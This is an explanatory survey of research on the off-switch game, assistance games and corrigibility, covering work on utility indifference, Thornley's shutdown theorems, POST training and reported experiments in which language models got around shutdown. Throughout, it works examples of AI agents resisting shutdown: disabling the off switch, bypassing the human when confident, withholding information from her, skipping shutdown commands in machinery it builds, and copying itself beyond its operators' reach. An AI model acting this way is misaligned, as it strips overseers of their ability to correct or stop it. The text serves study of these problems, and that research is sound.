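A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because a machine that is off can't achieve the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their game the robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can

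- act at once and bypass her, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by telling her what it plans and letting her either allow it (worth U) or press the off switch (worth 0).

If she chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold on average:

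E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most utility the robot can expect without deferring to her. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the delivery robot is standing at door A with the parcel while the customer watches through a camera. As before, the right door is worth +10 and the wrong one −20. If the robot gives door A a probability of 0.6, its options are worth

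- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching off: 0;
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose the robot is 95% sure of the door, and the customer presses the wrong button 20% of the time.

- Acting: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.
- Deferring: 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4.

The robot bypasses her because it calculates that she would prevent bad deliveries worth 0.8 but block good ones worth 1.9. At this level of confidence, it defers only to someone who errs less than 9.5% of the time. At a confidence of 0.6, that threshold would be 43%.

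A robot can be right to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But the robot relies on its own probabilities, so an overconfident robot can bypass a human when it should defer. If the robot is 95% sure of door A when the evidence supports only 60%, it acts, even though acting is worth −2 and deferring to the same error-prone customer is worth 3.2.

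For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for how much better deferring is than the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any choice of hers that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected loss if her corrections were unrelated to U. The first is the benefit of her corrections depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. If the human never errs and μ = 1, the robot gains 0.08 by deferring when σ is 1 and 0.40 when σ is 2.

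*The Off-Switch Game* recommends that a robot be exactly as uncertain about what people want as its evidence warrants, rather than as uncertain as possible. A robot that ignores good evidence is less useful to people, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Later papers changed the form of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models U as a chance move at the start, the standard treatment of unknown payoffs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot still never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In the delivery example, a robot certain that U is 10 would lose 2 by deferring to a customer who errs 20% of the time.

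Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also name as a limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose instead that the robot can scan the label perfectly, which lowers the payoff by 1. If the robot is 60% sure of door A and the customer errs 20% of the time, deferring to her is worth 3.2, while disabling the switch, scanning the label and then deciding is worth 5. The robot therefore prefers to disable the switch even though it is uncertain about what she wants, as the theory recommends it should be.

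### When the reward function contains a mistake

The theorem assumes that the robot's probabilities and its version of the reward function are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error violates this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

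For the faulty robot, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ will change its choice. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the result of −50 lowers the average by 2.5. Even if all the other cases earned the maximum of 2, they would add only 1.9, so the average is negative.

Adding a shutdown command alone doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If its programmers force it to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that doesn't take it. The reward is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will. Carey tries changing the rewards to prevent this and finds no reliable fix. Research on directly specifying shutdown behaviour faces the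 same difficulty.

The faulty robot violates the off-switch theorem's assumptions, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. One proposed remedy is for the robot to follow orders for a trial period, and to keep following them permanently if its model of the human predicts those orders badly. Carey replies that this check can fail too. If a robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one, it will find that it predicts the human's orders perfectly. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, ideally one that programmers can verify. Carey thinks a system with such a module could be described as an assistance game.

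### When each player sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

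| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. When it asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she still refuses it on version 1.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so the optimal assistant sometimes runs code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

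Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, even if both lack some information. When the human knows only some of what the assistant knows, the effects of more information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant stops deferring on one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

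An assistant that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer, which solves the problem. But limited communication can make the problem worse. In some games, adding one possible message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

The human in these games might not mind being bypassed, because the assistant does it only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, so a policy that maximizes it by avoiding shutdown could be bad for her. They also assume that asking her doesn't lower the payoff. In the delivery example with a 95% sure robot and a customer who never errs, deferring raises the expected payoff by only 1, so the robot would bypass her if interrupting her lowered the payoff by more than that.

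An assistant might also control what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. They find three reasons for a perfectly aligned assistant to take such actions.

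An assistant may hide information from a person because it has no other way to communicate something to her. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of available versions of some software. The assistant knows which of them are compatible with the rest of her system but can't send her a message. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. If she knows the policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list.

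The assistant may also want to learn what the human prefers. If she always picks the option she likes best at the moment, the assistant can't learn from her choice between two similar computers how she would choose between very different ones. It could find out by making one of the two look very different from the other.

Finally, she may make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual page, or only which is better from a short summary. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error in which people choose badly more often when the options are close in value. She averages 3.86 with the manual page and 3.93 with the summary, because with the summary she treats the better setting as worth 4 every time. The assistant therefore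 withholds the manual page.

Other findings make these results less worrying. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Even without messages, some optimal pair involves no interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of each action separately. A human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference and not deception. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

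Sharing the human's payoff also gives the assistant a reason to keep her informed. Suppose it installs software she needs for an experiment, the installation fails half the time, and the assistant can switch the error log on or off. Running the experiment is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only when the software works and averages 0.5. An assistant that maximizes her payoff therefore switches the log on, whereas one trained to get good ratings from people can have a reason to hide the errors.

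### Behaviour alone does not reveal goals

The robot learns θ by watching what the human does, so it needs a model of how goals lead to actions. It can't learn this model by watching her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

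Suppose a customer always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes what she likes best | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes what she likes least | Tea |
| Has no preference | Takes tea out of habit | Tea |

Watching the customer for longer won't help, since all three explanations predict every choice she will ever make. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards then implies that the observer's regret could be at least half of the maximum, whatever it does on the customer's behalf.

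Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not eliminate the second explanation, even though it looks absurd. They measure the simplicity of an explanation, as AIXI does, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. In any explanation of the customer's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function yields her policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy. "She does this regardless of what she wants" is about as short as that description, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account of her tastes, habits and usual mistakes is probably longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few bits, so the theory that she wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the truth.

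Only part of this is a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call their claims about simplicity semi-formal because those claims depend on what counts as a reasonable explanation and a reasonable programming language. As with the choice of universal machine in AIXI, someone could choose a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know which explanation was true.

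An observer therefore needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The machine must then be given them. A wrong assumption can reverse how the machine interprets the off switch. If the delivery robot gives door A a probability of 0.6 and assumes that the customer presses the wrong button more than 57% of the time, it will treat a press of the off switch as evidence that it should go ahead.

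### AssistanceZero

Optimal play in an assistance game is well defined once someone supplies a model of the human and a prior over her possible goals, and assumes that she has one coherent goal. For years researchers applied this framework only to tiny problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

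The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant work in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each can move, place a block or break one. The human can see a blueprint of a house and the assistant can't. Each correct placement or removal earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1. The houses come from an existing collection, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside to test the assistant on houses not used in training.

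Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself. The assistant trained with their best version of PPO built 7% of the house.

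AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search relies on rules that determine what each move leads to and who wins. An assistant has no such rules for what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and uses the predictions in its search. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

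Laidlaw and colleagues put as much care into the simulated human as into the algorithm. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models of human behavior with the recordings. Models designed to maximize the reward predicted people's actions badly and built too fast. Models that imitate people predicted their actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house, the best reward-maximizing model 100%, and an imitation model trained on all the recordings 41%. A model combining imitation and search finished 75% and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the imitation model, so the researchers used it as the simulated human.

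They then compared their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other had also learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which resembles the first stage of training a chatbot.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
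| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with a system trained on human ratings, because it is hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left.

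The experiment avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the researchers chose the goals. They gave each person a blueprint, so they could see how people act when they want a particular house, mistakes included. The normative assumption was that people were trying to build what was on the blueprint, which is safe in a building game. But researchers can't assign people their goals in real life and record what they do next. The collection of houses supplied the prior, and each goal stayed the same throughout. The definition also has a fixed θ that belongs to one person, so a couple who disagree about their new kitchen, or someone who changes their mind halfway through building it, would need a different model.

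Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the human and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it couldn't see the description, and little reason to fool the simulated human, because the judge could see it. The assistant might still learn to fool the judge, whose verdict would be a proxy for success, unlike the Minecraft score, which was a count of correct blocks.

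## Corrigibility: specifying an agent that accepts shutdown and correction

The robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because it is unsure what the human wants, and Carey's example showed that a programming error can remove that reason. Corrigibility researchers are looking for an agent that accepts shutdown and correction even if its designers have given it the wrong goal.

### The 2015 desiderata

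In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

They then study a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent observes this and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into a single function U, so that an agent maximizing U meets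 five desiderata:

1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 6. If disabling the button reduces its utility by 1, the agent expects 9 from doing so, and therefore disables it. If shutdown is instead worth 20, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from pressing it, so it presses the button itself.

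In this example, the agent disables the button if shutdown is worth less than 8 and presses it if shutdown is worth more than 10. Values in between are safe. But if the agent loses only 0.1 by disabling the button, the safe range runs from 9.8 to 10. The better the agent is at disabling buttons, the closer the value of shutdown must be to the value of carrying on. A designer can't set the right value of shutdown in advance, because the value of carrying on changes. It rises, for example, if the agent wins the lottery.

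Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by resisting, so it would search for methods that the penalties did not cover. They compare this approach to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a value for shutdown that adjusts itself. The technique is called *utility indifference*. In the three-step model, the agent's utility is

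- U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if its observation o is that nobody pressed the button;
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody did.

The compensating term f makes up the difference between the two cases:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | nobody presses; a₁] − E[U_S | somebody presses; a₁].

With expected values of 10 and 2, f is 8. If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, then

E[U] = (1 − p) · 10 + p · (2 + 8) = 10.

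The total no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. Disabling the button would subtract 1, lowering the total from 10 to 9 for any p.

This construction meets the first desideratum. By the time the agent sees the button pressed, it has already taken a₁, so f is a constant and the best final action is the one that U_S ranks highest. The construction also meets the fifth desideratum, in a sense, because before the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will.

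That certainty makes the fourth desideratum fail. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent can program the machines to stop safely on a shutdown command, or leave this out and save a little time. The agent's calculation, with illustrative numbers, is as follows.

| | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation f | Total if somebody presses |
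|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that stop | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Machines that don't stop | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves out the shutdown command to gain 0.01. The damage after a shutdown doesn't affect its choice, because f rises by as much as U_S falls. For the same reason, it would not give up anything to repair a broken button.

The second and third desiderata fail in a stranger way. Suppose the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average when nobody presses it is 10. The compensation raises the average when the button is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad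 news. An agent that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

Soares and colleagues think the coin problem might be solved by basing the compensation on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of on an average over the cases in which nobody presses it. They consider the fourth desideratum harder, because the compensation that removes the agent's incentive to resist also means the agent loses nothing by sabotage.

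In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) uses a more detailed model. He describes a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". The proof doesn't cover universes with forces strong enough to break the layer. His agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which is close to the requirement in Arbital's *Utility indifference* that an agent want to preserve the switch.

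### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) shows that the difficulty extends well beyond any one formula. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design.

The First Theorem connects what an agent prefers to what it does. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that it thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers, and cares about tampering with the button only for the results. Under these assumptions, the agent always tries to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and always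 tries to cause it if it prefers to shut down.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. By the Second Theorem, such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or considers them exactly equal, and if they are equal, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Any agent that maximizes a utility function has complete preferences.

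Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short or long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference if it can.

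The Third Theorem addresses the hope that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown because it would have to give up too much. Suppose the agent prefers 2 facts today and 5 tomorrow to 3 on each day, and likes 3 on each day at least as much as 3 today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer 2 today and 5 tomorrow to 3 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutting down tomorrow. If it preferred the shutdown, then by a similar argument it would give up facts to cause the shutdown. A more patient agent will give up more, and an agent without patience is of little use.

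These results are theorems, so any dispute is about whether real agents satisfy their conditions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that they do in the cases that matter. Thornley's agent chooses without having received a request to shut down, and Thorstad argues that a request could change its choice. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent to defying one. In reply to a related suggestion, Thornley says that "tampering with the button" is a complicated idea, and that nobody could be confident of having trained a strong and general enough aversion to it.

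Thorstad says that an agent can fail to do everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning. That is reasonable, but it relies on the agent caring enough about what people want. Soares and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would work even if the agent didn't care enough.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they did not meet in training. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, we can make another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours carrying on. If there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions therefore favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that trained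 networks do generalize. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though it has never encountered one.

Experiments with language models haven't settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. As Thorstad points out, the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear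 instructions.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's theorems imply that an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, so he looks for a condition that a useful agent could do without. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he chooses to drop completeness, and proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

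Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. If the fact-finding agent satisfied POST, it would always choose a short life with 4 facts over a short life with 3. But it would choose at random between a long life with 5 facts and a short life with 3, 4 or even 4,000. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the long life the same utility as short lives whose own utilities differ.

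This seems to suggest that the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that real choices don't determine for certain when the agent shuts down. Whatever the agent does, it should assign some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one. He then adds the condition that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes should not sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes every flavour at an ice cream shop equally, and whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel, won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

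This, together with POST and some further conditions, implies *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and must decide whether to resist shutdown.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it shuts down early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
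| Paperclips if it shuts down late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. In either case, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting does, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is attractive because it works even when the agent's goal is as worthless to people as making paperclips.

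The proof requires that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length of life and better at some length. Some ways of escaping control might not meet this requirement. Suppose the paperclip agent could copy itself to a larger data centre where its operators couldn't reach it and it would make paperclips faster. If it made 2 paperclips there in a short life and 4 in a long one, a neutral agent would move.

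Successors raise the same difficulty. A comment published with *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a later paper on the proposal, concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about them, because an agent would create subordinate agents if doing so looked good enough for every possible lifespan. The comment adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would give up nothing to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

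Another objection is that incomplete preferences don't last. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a short life with 4 facts. It might swap this for a long life with 5, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the long life for a short one with 3, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that noticed this danger might protect itself by making its preferences complete. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but he says an engineer only needs it to be possible.

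*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the same objection and also rejects Thornley's definition of lacking a preference. In the sense the paper considers relevant, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it won't give up either to get the other, which is different from choosing between them at random. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different agents.

### Training agents to be neutral

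POST has an advantage over most formal proposals about shutdown, because researchers can train small systems to satisfy it and measure the result. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, do this with a reward function called DReST, short for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. The agent plays the same small maze many times. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

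λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so a length becomes less rewarding each time the agent chooses it. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory in each of the first four rounds has its next reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and by 1.23 if it switches to the short one.

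The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible given that length.

The main maze has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A round lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only if it presses the button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. They measured *usefulness* by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

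| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button to delay shutdown, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Dividing by m requires the designer to know how much the agent could collect, which would be unrealistic for a complicated task. In a separate test without this division, one coin was always worth 1 and the researchers varied the value of the other from 0.1 to 10. Neutrality, measured as entropy, stayed above 0.5 throughout. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time, so these agents could still strongly favor one length. Thornley and colleagues argue that any real randomness is enough, since it makes no sense to toss a biased coin and then give something up to bias it further.

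*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. The maze-playing networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality in mazes they had not seen in training. To the researchers' surprise, they were also 11% to 18% more useful in the new mazes than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training mazes.

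For the language models, Cullen and colleagues wrote 2,048 training questions with four options each: good and bad versions of a short trajectory and a long one. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose at random between the two good options. On 500 new questions about different kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models gave the bad options negligible probability.

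A harder test, which the training had not covered, was whether the models would accept lower scores to avoid shutdown. In each of another 500 questions, one option made shutdown more likely to come later rather than sooner. As in the paperclip example, that option raised the overall expected score but lowered the score for each length of life, so a neutral agent would never choose it.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
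|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The improvement is large and in the direction the theory predicts, but neutrality requires a probability of zero. A model that chose according to these probabilities would still influence its shutdown in a quarter to a third of cases. The control questions were also less encouraging for Llama. It avoided influencing shutdown even when influencing it would not lower its score, or would raise its score for every length of life, so it may have learned to avoid the topic rather than to be neutral. In an earlier version of the experiment, where a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, the training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

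Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In the main maze, a DReST agent averages 2.5 because it collects the coin worth 2 half the time, while an ordinary agent collects 3. If the coin in the long life were worth 100, the DReST agent would average 51 and the ordinary agent 100, yet both would score perfectly on the researchers' measure of usefulness. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not having paid their taxes.

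Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word. Thornley argues that in real use, where every choice leaves it uncertain how long the agent will run, a neutral agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will shut down, and that it can still do its job well. The researchers have not yet tested that claim.

### Three wider definitions

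POST leaves out most of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility. Other researchers have tried to define more of it.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call the human *vigilant* if she asks the agent to shut down whenever it needs to, though she may also ask at other times. The agent is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever she asks. These two conditions are not enough to protect her, because the agent could make itself indispensable. If it had taken over a hospital's power supply, for example, shutting it down could be so harmful that even a vigilant human wouldn't ask. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the agent to be *cautious*, which means keeping things in a state where shutting down would do no harm on average. They call the combination *shutdown instructability* and prove that it protects the human from harm on average.

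Shutdown instructability requires the instruction to lead to a complete shutdown, so it covers subordinate agents, which utility indifference does not. But it still allows the agent to manipulate the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown. Vigilance also depends on her knowing enough to recognize when she should ask for shutdown, so the agent has to keep her informed as well as obey her.

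Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the priorities into the agent. Instead of one utility function, the agent has five, called heads, in a strict order:

1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact on the world beyond its task;
5. doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, suppose each head scores either 0 or 1 and the weights are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. Failing to defer lowers the total by 10,000, while perfect scores on all the other heads add up to 1,111. For the agent on the construction site, a gain of 0.01 therefore could not make up for losing a working shutdown command.

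Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable off-switch game, where Garber and colleagues' assistant sometimes ran code without asking. Their assistant maximized a single payoff it shared with the human, whereas Nayebi's agent values deference separately from the task and ranks it higher. A further theorem bounds the probability of a safety violation for agents that act over many steps and create other agents, even if the agent has learned each head imperfectly and plans imperfectly.

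Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way, no algorithm can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, as the proof of Rice's theorem does, and it doesn't rule out narrower guarantees, such as efficiently certifying safety over a fixed number of steps. The guarantees apply to the heads as Nayebi defines them, so someone still has to judge whether the formal versions of truthfulness and low impact match their ordinary meanings.

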